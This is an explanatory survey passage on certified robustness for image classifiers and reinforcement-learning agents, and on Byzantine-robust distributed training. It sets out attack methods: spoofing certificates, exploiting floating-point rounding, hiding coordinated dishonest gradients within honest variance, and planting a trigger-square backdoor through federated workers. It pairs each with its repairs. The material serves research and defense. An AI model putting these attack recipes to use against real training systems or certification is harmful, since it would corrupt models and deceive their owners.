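The Shadow Attack needs large changes, and some of its pictures look odd. In November 2025, Vo, Haq and colleagues showed in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that much smaller changes are enough. Their attack, GhostCert, finds the regions of a picture that most influence the classifier, follows the natural outlines of the objects there, and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested it on ImageNet, with 100 correctly labeled pictures for each classifier and noise level.

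GhostCert caused a wrong label almost every time against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, GhostCert still succeeded more than 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying, was the hardest to fool, but GhostCert still succeeded 30% to 100% of the time, depending on how much it could change the image.

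In one of Vo and colleagues' examples, the original picture had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it by 13.28 and got a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label, while GhostCert moved it by only 4 and got 1.23. Spoofing was less effective against the ensemble at σ = 1, where the spoofed radii were smaller than the original ones. Vo and colleagues also asked people which attack's pictures looked more natural, and participants chose GhostCert's 58% to 74% of the time. That shows an improvement on the older attack, but because participants compared two altered pictures, it doesn't establish that viewers would miss the alteration.

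Both groups of attackers say that the certificates they obtained are valid. The theorem also sets a minimum distance that an attacker must move a picture to spoof a certificate. If two certified pictures have different labels, their balls can't overlap, because a picture in the overlap would need both labels. The pictures must therefore be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. In the GhostCert example that sum is 1.63, and the attacker moved the picture by 4. An attacker who wants a radius as large as the original's has to move the picture at least twice that radius. The theorem therefore still holds, but a large radius is not a reliable sign that a picture is genuine or its label correct.

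### Proofs with exact numbers, programs with rounded ones

In the next group of attacks, the attacker stays inside the computed radius and still changes the label. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each calculation. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, an attacker may be able to change the label with a perturbation whose size falls between the two.

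In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched systematically for attacks that succeed within a classifier's computed radius. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which labels x by the sign of w·x + b. Its exact radius is the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Their search moves straight toward the boundary until it reaches the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighboring floating-point values. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the program computed a radius of 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller change, of size 333.6087764918924, altered the label.

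The computed size of the change is rounded, so it may be smaller than the true size. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. The lenient count measures the change with ordinary arithmetic. The strict count uses an upper limit on the change's true size, so every success it includes is a real violation of the certificate.

| Classifier | Success, lenient count | Success, strict count |
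|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear digit classifiers, worst of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Very small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small network, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time and too small the other half. True violations are much rarer under the strict count, though an exact certificate should allow none.

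Rounding errors can grow with the number of calculations. An error in the thirteenth decimal place hardly matters to someone who runs an image classifier, but in a linear classifier that Jin and colleagues built from very large and very small numbers, the error reached about 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore not a sound repair. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up at every step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. With this repair, attacks on the random linear classifiers never succeeded. Jin and colleagues left building it into verifiers for neural networks to later work.

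Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They suspect some of the successes were luck, because the attackers took a simple majority of a limited number of noisy votes and tried many candidates. The original figures are consistent with this, since at the noise level with the highest success rate, using 10,000 samples instead of 100 reduced the rate from 21.11% to 4.79%.

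Voráček and Hein then found a more serious problem, caused by floating-point arithmetic. Smoothing works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap, so votes at one picture carry information about the other. On a computer, the two sets of copies can be almost completely distinct, because adding noise to a number leaves traces of that number in the last digits. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a single pixel value that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always would. In floating-point arithmetic, the result matched for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although 0 is only 0.82 away and has the other label.

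Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two classes. The smoothed classifier got every picture right with a certified radius of 3, yet each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this to fake certificates on a known test set, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognize emissions tests. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary networks, so their examples show only that the usual software can certify something false.

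Their repair rounds each noisy picture to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly, using fair coin flips and probabilities calculated to any precision needed. This lowers the radius around 210/255 to the correct value, 0.6. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the time per picture rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds.

The increase in time is small because the same saved noise is used for every picture; without this reuse, each picture takes 31.7 seconds. Voráček and Hein note that reuse keeps each certificate valid, though failures on different pictures are no longer independent. But the 0.1% failure limit applies to a picture chosen without regard to the saved noise. An attacker who obtained the noise could search for a picture on which those samples gave a misleading vote. Reuse is therefore safe against an oblivious adversary,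 but a defender who expects the attacker to know the noise should draw new noise for each picture.

In all these cases the theorem is correct and its implementation failed, because the program did not meet the conditions of the proof.

### One altered input for many predictions

Certificates can also be too pessimistic, guarding against more than any attacker could do. Some classifiers make many predictions from one input, such as a graph neural network that labels every paper in a citation network or a segmentation program that labels every pixel of a street scene. The simple way to certify them is to check each prediction separately and count those that no permitted change can alter. This lets the adversary use a different altered input against each prediction, but a real attacker has to submit one input for all of them.

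Let I_n(x′) be 1 if prediction n survives the altered input x′ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Σ over n of [min over x′ of I_n(x′)] ≤ min over x′ of [Σ over n of I_n(x′)].

The left side is the separate count, and the right side is the number of predictions that survive the worst single input. The separate count is therefore never too high, but it may be far too low, as with the rectangular sets in planning.

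Suppose an attacker may change 20 words in a collection of 100 papers. Each paper's label depends only on words in its own neighborhood, and no two neighborhoods overlap. Five changes in a neighborhood may alter the label, but fewer cannot. Checking each label separately certifies none of them, because the attacker could make all 20 changes in any one neighborhood. But 20 changes can alter at most four labels in total, so at least 96 must stay the same.

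Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, whose method first appeared in 2021, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. In a graph network with k layers, a label depends only on items within k links. The procedure first finds, for each label n, the smallest number of changes p_n that its separate certificate can't rule out. It then looks for the most damaging way to spread the total budget B over the items. If b_m is the number of changes to item m, label n counts as safe when the changes in its neighborhood add up to less than p_n. The task is

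minimize the number of safe labels, subject to Σ b_m ≤ B.

Schuchardt and colleagues also relax this to a problem that computers can solve quickly. The relaxed problem's answer may be too low but never too high, so the guarantee still holds. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The network and the attacker were the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from requiring the attacker to use one graph.

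*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) shows that requiring the attacker to use a single input does not strengthen the guarantee if every separate certificate is an ordinary ball around the same original input. A change of size ε then falls outside every ball with a radius of ε or less, whatever its direction, so the attacker never has to choose between targets. The requirement restricts the attacker only when different predictions depend on different parts of the input.

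Many image networks use the whole picture to label each pixel but rely mainly on what is nearby. For these, localized smoothing divides the picture into a grid and uses a different pattern of noise for each cell's labels, with little noise in and around the cell and more farther away. The resulting certificates record how sensitive each label is to changes in each region, and the same kind of budget calculation can then combine them. On segmentation and graph tasks, the method achieved both higher accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods.

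### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They point out that a certificate gives a distance from an input within which the classifier assigns every picture the same label. Researchers usually describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the input's current label is right. Researchers know the right label in a test, but nobody knows it in use, so a certificate can't show whether an input is clean or attacked. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified distances because they often lie near a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical support, and the CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues go against it.

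They add that words such as "guarantee" and "certified defense" may lead owners to skip other precautions, and certificates would then provide "more security theater than actual security". Certificates can even help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to learn where adversarial examples can't be. It produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an outsider who can only send queries, but anyone with a copy of the model can compute the certificates.

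Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They accept this but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit, though they offer no measurements of how people behave. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists. They answer that the misunderstanding will spread as more people use the tools.

A stronger argument for certificates is that no spoofing attack has lowered a certified accuracy, because each one had to perturb inputs beyond the ball. By contrast, several uncertified defenses lost all or nearly all of their claimed accuracy to better attacks within the same budget. Rounding attacks did succeed inside the ball, but there are sound repairs, and the repair for smoothing has almost no downside.

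Certified accuracy also avoids the problem of the unknown label. If clean pictures resemble the test set and an attacker then changes each by less than 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier will still label about 49% of them correctly, whatever the attack. The owner doesn't need to know which pictures the attacker changed. The 49% figure applies to the whole stream of pictures, and researchers can check it in advance using labeled data, but a certificate on a single incoming picture doesn't show where that picture came from.

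The value of a certificate with a radius of 0.5 depends on whether real attackers would stay within that radius, and the radius alone doesn't show this. Cullen and colleagues observe that a radius of 2 around an image might include every image in one dataset but no other image in another. They want researchers to test certificates on data from actual applications and to report radii in terms that the systems' operators can interpret.

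## Certificates for agents that act over many steps

An image classifier makes one decision about each picture, but a robot or a game-playing program makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and someone who tampers with its sensors can watch how it reacts before tampering again. Training an attacker against such an agent, as researchers did with the simulated robots, shows only how much damage that attacker can do. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a lower limit on an agent's reward that holds against every attacker with a given budget.

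Their agent adds new Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each observation and acts on the result. Unlike a smoothed image classifier, it takes no vote among noisy copies. The adversary adds a change ε_t to the observation at step t, which alters what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. Its budget B covers a whole episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + ‖ε₃‖² + …) ≤ B.

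The adversary may choose each change after seeing all the earlier states, actions and noise.

### How an agent's actions reveal its noise

One can apply the theorem for images to a whole episode by treating its observations as one long image. This works if the adversary chooses all its changes in advance, because the noisy episodes then follow a Gaussian distribution and the attack shifts that distribution by a fixed distance.

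Kumar and colleagues use a two-step episode to show what goes wrong when the adversary watches the agent. At the first step, the noisy readings with and without the attack follow two overlapping bell curves, as they would for an image. The agent's action depends on its noisy reading, so the action reveals something about the noise. The adversary can then push the second reading one way if the first noise was high and another way if it was low. This moves different parts of the distribution in different directions, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian. The image proof compares two Gaussians of the same shape, so it doesn't cover this case.

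An invented game shows how much an adversary can gain by waiting to see the agent's first move. A sensor's true reading is 0 at both steps, and the noise has σ = 1. The agent turns left if its noisy reading is negative and right if it is positive, and it wins if its two turns differ. Without an attack, it wins half the time. If an adversary with a budget of B = 1 must fix both changes in advance, it does best to push both readings the same way by 0.71, and the agent still wins 36% of the time. If the adversary can wait for the first turn and then spend the whole budget pushing the second reading in the direction of that turn, the agent wins only 16% of the time.

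Watching the agent therefore helps this adversary a great deal. Yet the image formula also gives 16%, or Φ(−1), for a starting probability of ½ and a shift of one standard deviation. The formula holds here against an adversary its proof does not cover. One game is not enough to establish that the formula always holds against such adversaries, and some streaming algorithms need far more memory once the adversary can adapt.

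### Reducing every adversary to a single push

Let p be the probability that the noisy agent, without an attack, achieves some result, such as a total reward of at least 100. Kumar and colleagues prove that against any adversary with budget B this probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the image formula with B in place of the distance between two pictures. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the event whose probability an attack can reduce most, among all events that have probability p without the attack. That event consists of the outcomes with the lowest ratio of probability density with the attack to density without it. The environment's own randomness cancels out of this ratio because the environment responds to the agent's actions in the same way whether noise or an attacker caused them. Only the Gaussian noise and the adversary's changes remain.

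The proof then replaces the adversary with simpler ones, none of which gives a higher worst-case probability:

1. Remove the adversary's own randomness. If it flips coins, some result of the flips is at least as harmful as the average, so it can always act on that result.
2. Make it spend its whole budget, by enlarging the last change until nothing is left.
3. Merge its last two changes. Suppose it has R left and spends a on the first of them. The size of the other must then be √(R² − a²), so only its direction is still open. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so the direction makes no difference to the worst case. Together the two changes do as much damage as a single change of size √(a² + R² − a²) = R at the earlier step.
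4. Repeat the merging until one change of size B remains, applied to the first number in the first observation.

This leaves a bell curve shifted by B, to which the image formula applies. Kumar and colleagues call the central result the adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma.

The lemma concerns the worst case over all games with the same p, including games decided by the first observation. Kumar and colleagues construct such a game and show that an early attack lowers the probability exactly to the limit, so no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the game. A real attacker should not always strike at the first step, however. In the turning game, an adversary that spends its whole budget on the first reading achieves nothing, because the agent still wins half the time.

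Suppose an agent with σ = 0.2 wins 95% of its rounds of the video game Pong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, its guaranteed win rate is Φ(0.645), or 74%, against an adversary with a budget of 0.2, and 36% against one with a budget of 0.4. These budgets are small, like the certified radii for images. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can change about 2,600 of the roughly 700,000 pixel values in a round of 100 frames, each by one step out of 255.

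When the reward is a score rather than a win or a loss, the formula applies separately to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 point with probability 90% and at least 2 points, the maximum, with probability 60%. Its average score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 points. With B = σ/2, the two probabilities can fall no lower than 78.3% and 40.3%, so the guaranteed average is about 1.19 points.

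### Certifying each action or the total reward

Earlier certificates for agents usually worked one step at a time, proving that a change of at most ε to the current observation could not alter the action. If every action in an episode passes this test, such changes cannot affect the total reward either, but if even one action fails, the certificate gives no useful limit on the total.

Kumar and colleagues use Pong to explain why a step-by-step certificate is too strict. The agent's move matters a lot when the ball is about to reach its paddle and very little when the ball is flying away, but even a harmless change of action invalidates the certificate. A certificate for the total reward allows some actions to change.

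The two approaches also tend to use different budgets. A per-step budget gives the adversary the same allowance at every step, which planning theorists call rectangular. Over 100 steps, an allowance of 0.02 per step comes to 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 in the measure that Kumar and colleagues use. An adversary with an episode budget of 0.2 could make all of those changes, or it could change only the frame in which the ball reaches the paddle, by 0.2, which is ten times the per-step limit.

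Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, published in the same month, keep the per-step budget and offer three kinds of certificate. The first covers single actions. For each action, the agent averages its estimate of the future reward over many noisy copies of the current observation, and then takes the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change smaller than

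r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the choice. This radius is small when the two actions are worth about the same, which is when the choice matters least. In Pong, the radius rises and falls periodically as the game goes on. Wu and colleagues give a ball flying toward the paddle as an example of a state in which the agent is confident. Their measurements fit the objection that step-by-step certificates are weakest where they are least needed.

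The second certificate covers the total reward. For an episode of H steps, it uses the same expression as policy smoothing, with B = ε√H. But the proof treats the adversary's changes as a fixed list, so it covers only an adversary that ignores the agent's noise. Kumar and colleagues' theorem also applies here, because an adaptive adversary that stays within ε at each step never exceeds ε√H in total, and the agent adds its noise in the same way in both papers. The *CROP* formula therefore holds for adaptive adversaries too, although the paper's own proof does not show this.

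The third certificate needs no such help. It applies to environments without randomness, where a program can work out which actions the adversary could cause in each state, follow all of them, and report the lowest total reward it finds. The search covers every sequence of actions that an adaptive adversary could cause, but it can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues also point out that an environment without randomness makes the task too easy in one respect, because an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. They therefore ran their Atari games in a version that randomly repeats some of the agent's actions.

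*CROP* also compares nine ways of training an agent. RadialRL, which trains explicitly against worst-case changes, did best on the road-crossing game Freeway. A version of SA-MDP, which penalizes agents whose actions change under small disturbances, did best on Pong. With all nine methods, the agents had far stronger certificates on Freeway than on Pong.

### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control problems and two Atari games:

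| Task | Each observation | Length of an episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | up to 200 steps | steps for which the pole stays up |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 picture | typically about 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 picture | 250 steps | game score |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its goal, otherwise 0 |

Certificates that check whether an action stays the same do not work for Mountain Car. Its action is a continuous acceleration, which almost any change in the observation alters slightly.

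For each task, they ran 10,000 episodes with noise but no attack, and used the results to calculate, for each budget B, a reward that the agent would exceed with 95% confidence. As with images, the number of samples limits how large an attack the guarantee can cover. Even for an agent that won all 10,000 rounds of Pong, the guaranteed win rate falls below one half once B passes about 3.4σ. Cartpole needs a separate estimate for each of 200 steps, so they used the union bound and raised each estimate's confidence level to 99.975%.

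The paper also reports an attack on ordinary agents that add no noise. The attack saves its budget for moments when, by the agent's own estimates, a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward. On Cartpole and one-round Pong, these agents earned less under this attack than smoothed agents are guaranteed to earn under any attack with the same budget. The paper doesn't make this claim for Freeway or Mountain Car.

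A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow for. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak. They note that the attack may be too weak because it searches for a change that misleads the agent on average over the noise, while the agent acts on a single draw of noise at each step. A change that works on average may fail on that draw.

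The certificates were clearly too pessimistic for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. They guaranteed less reward than an undefended agent earned under attack. The theorem must also hold for games in which one early change ruins everything that follows, whereas in Pong each round starts almost afresh. An attacker who perturbs each of 25 rounds by σ needs a total budget of √25 × σ = 5σ, and at that budget 10,000 episodes are too few for a useful guarantee. Adding five times as much noise wouldn't help, because the agent could no longer see the ball well enough to play.

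### Where the proof stops

Allowing for adaptive adversaries doesn't change the formula or the noise the agent adds. But the merging step depends on a budget that adds up squared changes and on noise with the same shape in every direction, so other budgets or other noise would need a new argument. The theorem also requires an episode with a limited number of steps.

The guarantee still assumes that the noise at each step is independent of everything the adversary knows, which may include all the past noise. An adversary that could predict the next draw, for instance because the random number generator was badly chosen, could steer the noisy observation into a narrow weak spot that random noise would almost never hit.

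The adversary in these proofs can alter only observations. In the experiments, it alters each frame once, when the frame first appears, and can't later edit the agent's memory. The guarantee also holds only if the environment behaves in deployment as it did in the test episodes used to estimate p. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) studies an attacker that violates this condition by observing the certification and changing its behavior afterward.

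*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends the certificates to an ℓ₁ budget, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, and to a limit on how many of the agent's actions an attacker may replace. It also reports higher guaranteed rewards than policy smoothing under the kind of budget policy smoothing uses, especially on Freeway. However, the policy smoothing limit is already exact when the distribution of unattacked rewards is known, because in some games a single push lowers the chance of reaching each score to its limit at once. A valid improvement can therefore come only from making better use of a limited number of test episodes.

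Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, change how the agent is trained rather than the formula for its guarantee. They found that a smoothed agent's guaranteed reward drops quickly to zero as the attack budget grows, and is well below what the same agent earns without noise. Their training method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so that noise and small attacks change fewer decisions. Adding this goal directly to ordinary training made the agent overestimate its future rewards, so they train a second network in the ordinary way and have the agent imitate its actions while widening the gap. The guaranteed reward was up to twice that of earlier training methods, but the method works only for tasks with a fixed list of actions.

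Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalizes variable rewards as well as low ones. On a simulated moon landing, Cartpole and a machine replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than agents trained only for average reward, particularly at large budgets, but training agents to be too cautious lowered the guarantees again.

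Li and colleagues assume in their derivation that the adversary changes only the first observation. They cite Kumar and colleagues, who proved in their work on policy smoothing that this is the worst case, but only for one kind of budget. Li and colleagues state their result for every ℓ_p budget, which limits the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. For p up to 2, the assumption is safe, because every attack within such a budget is also within a policy smoothing budget of the same size. For larger p, the adversary gains by spreading its changes over many steps. With p = 4 and an episode of 256 steps, it can shift the noise four times as far as an adversary confined to the first step, so a certificate that considers only the first step could be false. The moon landing results use p = 1 and p = 2, where the policy smoothing theorem supports the assumption.

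## Shared training with dishonest participants who coordinate over time

Policy smoothing limits what an attacker can do over a whole episode. The first defenses for shared training used a weaker limit that applied to each round separately, and attackers learned to make small errors add up across rounds.

In distributed training, many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round a central server sends out the current parameters x. Each worker i calculates a gradient gᵢ on a random sample of data, and the server moves the model against the average gradient:

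x ← x − η(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n,

where η sets the size of the step. In federated training, the workers are devices or institutions that keep their data to themselves, such as phones that together train a keyboard's word predictor. The server can't check what data a worker used, or whether it did the calculation at all.

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. The usual threat model assumes that dishonest participants know everything the honest ones send and can plan together, but make up less than half of the total.

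### Replacing the average

A single dishonest worker can move an average anywhere. Suppose four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for some parameter, and a fifth sends −100. The honest mean is 1.1, but the average of all five is −19.12. Three common replacements handle this well:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, as many at each end as there may be dishonest workers, and averages the rest. Here that gives 0.97.
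- Krum adopts the whole message of one worker, the one with the closest neighbors. If q of n workers may be dishonest, it adds up each message's squared distances to the nearest n − q − 2 others and picks the lowest total. Here it picks 1.0.

The median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 0.97 and 1.2, whatever the fifth worker sends. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) states this kind of guarantee in general form. Let δ be the share of dishonest workers, and let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest messages. A robust rule returns a result whose expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most cδρ², where c is a constant that depends on the rule. No rule can guarantee an error of smaller order than δρ², because a dishonest worker can always send what an honest worker with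 an unusual sample would send.

Median-like rules need well-behaved noise even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the pictures showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With one picture per worker in each round, classifiers trained using the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits.

### Small pushes in the same direction

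The guarantee limits the size of the error in each round, but not its direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is within 0.2 of the honest mean of 0.1 but has the wrong sign, so the server moves the model the wrong way. The attack gets easier as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks toward zero while the noise remains. Xie and colleagues stress that the earlier theorems are correct but do not ensure that training succeeds.

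In this attack, every dishonest worker sends the honest mean multiplied by a negative number. Krum's designers had tried a large multiple, which Krum rejects, but a small one works. If six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three dishonest ones all send −0.1, Krum picks −0.1 because identical messages are each other's closest neighbors.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides within the normal variation among honest workers' messages. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and all the dishonest workers send the mean plus z standard deviations. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are dishonest. If two of the 26 honest values are even higher than the attacker's value, only 24 are lower, so the attacker's value becomes the median. With normally distributed noise, about two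 of the honest values lie more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.4 usually succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest workers' messages, because it can make these estimates from its own workers' data.

On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues used a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They tested a push of one standard deviation with 51 workers, about 20% of them dishonest. Bulyan combines Krum and the trimmed mean.

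| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum lost 33% of its accuracy with only 5% of workers dishonest. The plain average did best because the honest workers diluted the dishonest workers' influence, but a server can't rely on it because a single worker can ruin the average by sending −100.

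Attackers can also use the same leeway to plant a backdoor. When 24% of workers were dishonest, digit classifiers trained under the three robust rules labeled nearly every picture with a bright square in its corner as a zero. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point, so the server would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested how much of the damage depends on timing. They repeated Baruch and colleagues' attack against the trimmed mean but reversed the direction of the push every round. The pushes were as large as before, but they canceled out and the model trained normally. Similarly, the simulated robots kept their balance better when the disturbances alternated than when they stayed constant.

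### Why a server without memory cannot recover

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all do. For any such rule there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ,

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

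A model with a single parameter x and loss μx²/2 illustrates the size of this error. The loss is lowest at x = 0, and the true gradient is μx. If the attacker adds a constant bias −b, the server follows μx − b and stops where that is zero, at x = b/μ, where the loss is b²/(2μ). If the attacker can hide a bias with b² = δσ², then for δ = 0.2, σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, b is about 0.45, so x stops at about 4.5 and the loss is 1 instead of 0. A flatter loss (smaller μ) increases the error, because x must move further from 0 before the true gradient cancels the bias.

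The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. In the first, with the same numbers as before and 160 workers, everyone is honest, but each gradient has a one in 30 chance of being 5.5 lower than μx. These low values are genuine, and they put the minimum at about x = 1.8. In the second, every honest gradient is exactly μx, so the minimum is at 0, but 32 dishonest workers imitate the low values, sending as many each round as chance would have produced in the first situation. The server receives the same collection of numbers either way, so its answer must be wrong in at least one situation.

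The two situations differ only in which workers send the low values. In the first, the workers change each round, while in the second they are always the same 32.

A server could also shrink σ by having workers use larger samples. But Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, 2024) calculate that for training over T rounds, the sample size would have to grow in proportion to T, so total work would grow with T².

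### Averaging each worker over time

Karimireddy and colleagues' repair uses the names. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, called worker momentum, and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ.

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, or 100 rounds for β = 0.99. An honest worker's noise is independent from round to round, so it mostly cancels out. If the true gradient barely changes, the spread of honest messages falls to 23% of its original size with β = 0.9 and to 7% with β = 0.99. A steady push doesn't cancel out, so with β = 0.99 a push of one original standard deviation lies about 14 of the reduced standard deviations from the honest mean, where any robust rule can reject it. To stay hidden, the attacker has to shrink the push to 7% of its original size, which in the example lowers the final loss from 1 to 0.005.

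The second part of the repair, centered clipping, replaces the median. The server starts from the previous round's result v and calculates

v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server leaves messages within a distance τ of v unchanged and pulls more distant ones in to that distance. No worker can move the result by more than τ/n, but unusual honest workers keep some influence, which they would lose under a median.

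With worker momentum and any rule that meets the general guarantee, the average squared gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)),

so the error now shrinks toward zero as training continues. The dishonest workers still slow training down. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, the formula implies about six times as many rounds for the same result, ignoring constants.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of whom 5 were dishonest, or 11 for the attack by Xie and colleagues. Momentum helped nearly every rule. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests, and against both attacks from 2019 it performed almost as well as training without attackers. The proof for centered clipping covers at most 10% dishonest workers, a smaller share than in these tests.

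Momentum can matter even more when participants add noise to their messages for privacy, because the noise makes attacks harder to detect. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that removing a form of server-side momentum lowered accuracy by more than 30% in extreme cases, including centered clipping on handwritten digits.

### When the dishonest workers change

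The repair has its own independence assumption. Karimireddy and colleagues state openly that the same workers must be dishonest throughout training. If the attacker could choose a new set each round, it could make the low values in the second situation come from different workers every time, as in the first. The names would then not help distinguish the two situations, and the lower bound would apply to every method, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues' earlier threat model allowed such changes.

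Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that a dishonest worker can't pretend to be someone else, but an attacker can still take over different registered machines at different times. The original guarantee covers this if the server counts every machine the attacker ever controls as dishonest and the total is small enough. The guarantee fails when the attacker controls too many machines over the whole run, even if it controls only a few at a time.

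Dorfman and colleagues showed that an attack designed for worker momentum can bias all the workers' running averages at once with only about √T changes in which workers are dishonest over T rounds. This works because a worker that becomes honest again keeps sending an average that includes its earlier false gradients. A long memory therefore makes these changes more harmful, although it protects against a fixed set of attackers. In a test on handwritten digits, 8 of 17 workers were dishonest, and the researchers drew a new set of 8 at regular intervals. Training with momentum β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over only about 10 rounds, training went well even when the set changed every 20.

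DynaBRO keeps almost no memory between rounds. In each round, the server requests a random number of gradients from every worker, usually a few but occasionally many, and combines each worker's gradients before applying a robust rule. It gives the rare large samples extra weight, so the average bias is almost as low as if every sample were large. The expected number of gradients per round grows only with the logarithm of T.

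DynaBRO can handle a new set of dishonest workers in every round, as long as the set stays the same while the workers calculate that round's gradients. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the server receives several gradients from each worker before the set changes. DynaBRO also tolerates about √T rounds in which the set changes partway through, with almost no loss of speed. The proof assumes that the noise is strictly limited and that all workers draw on the same data. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better when few workers were dishonest at a time, and DynaBRO did much better when many were.

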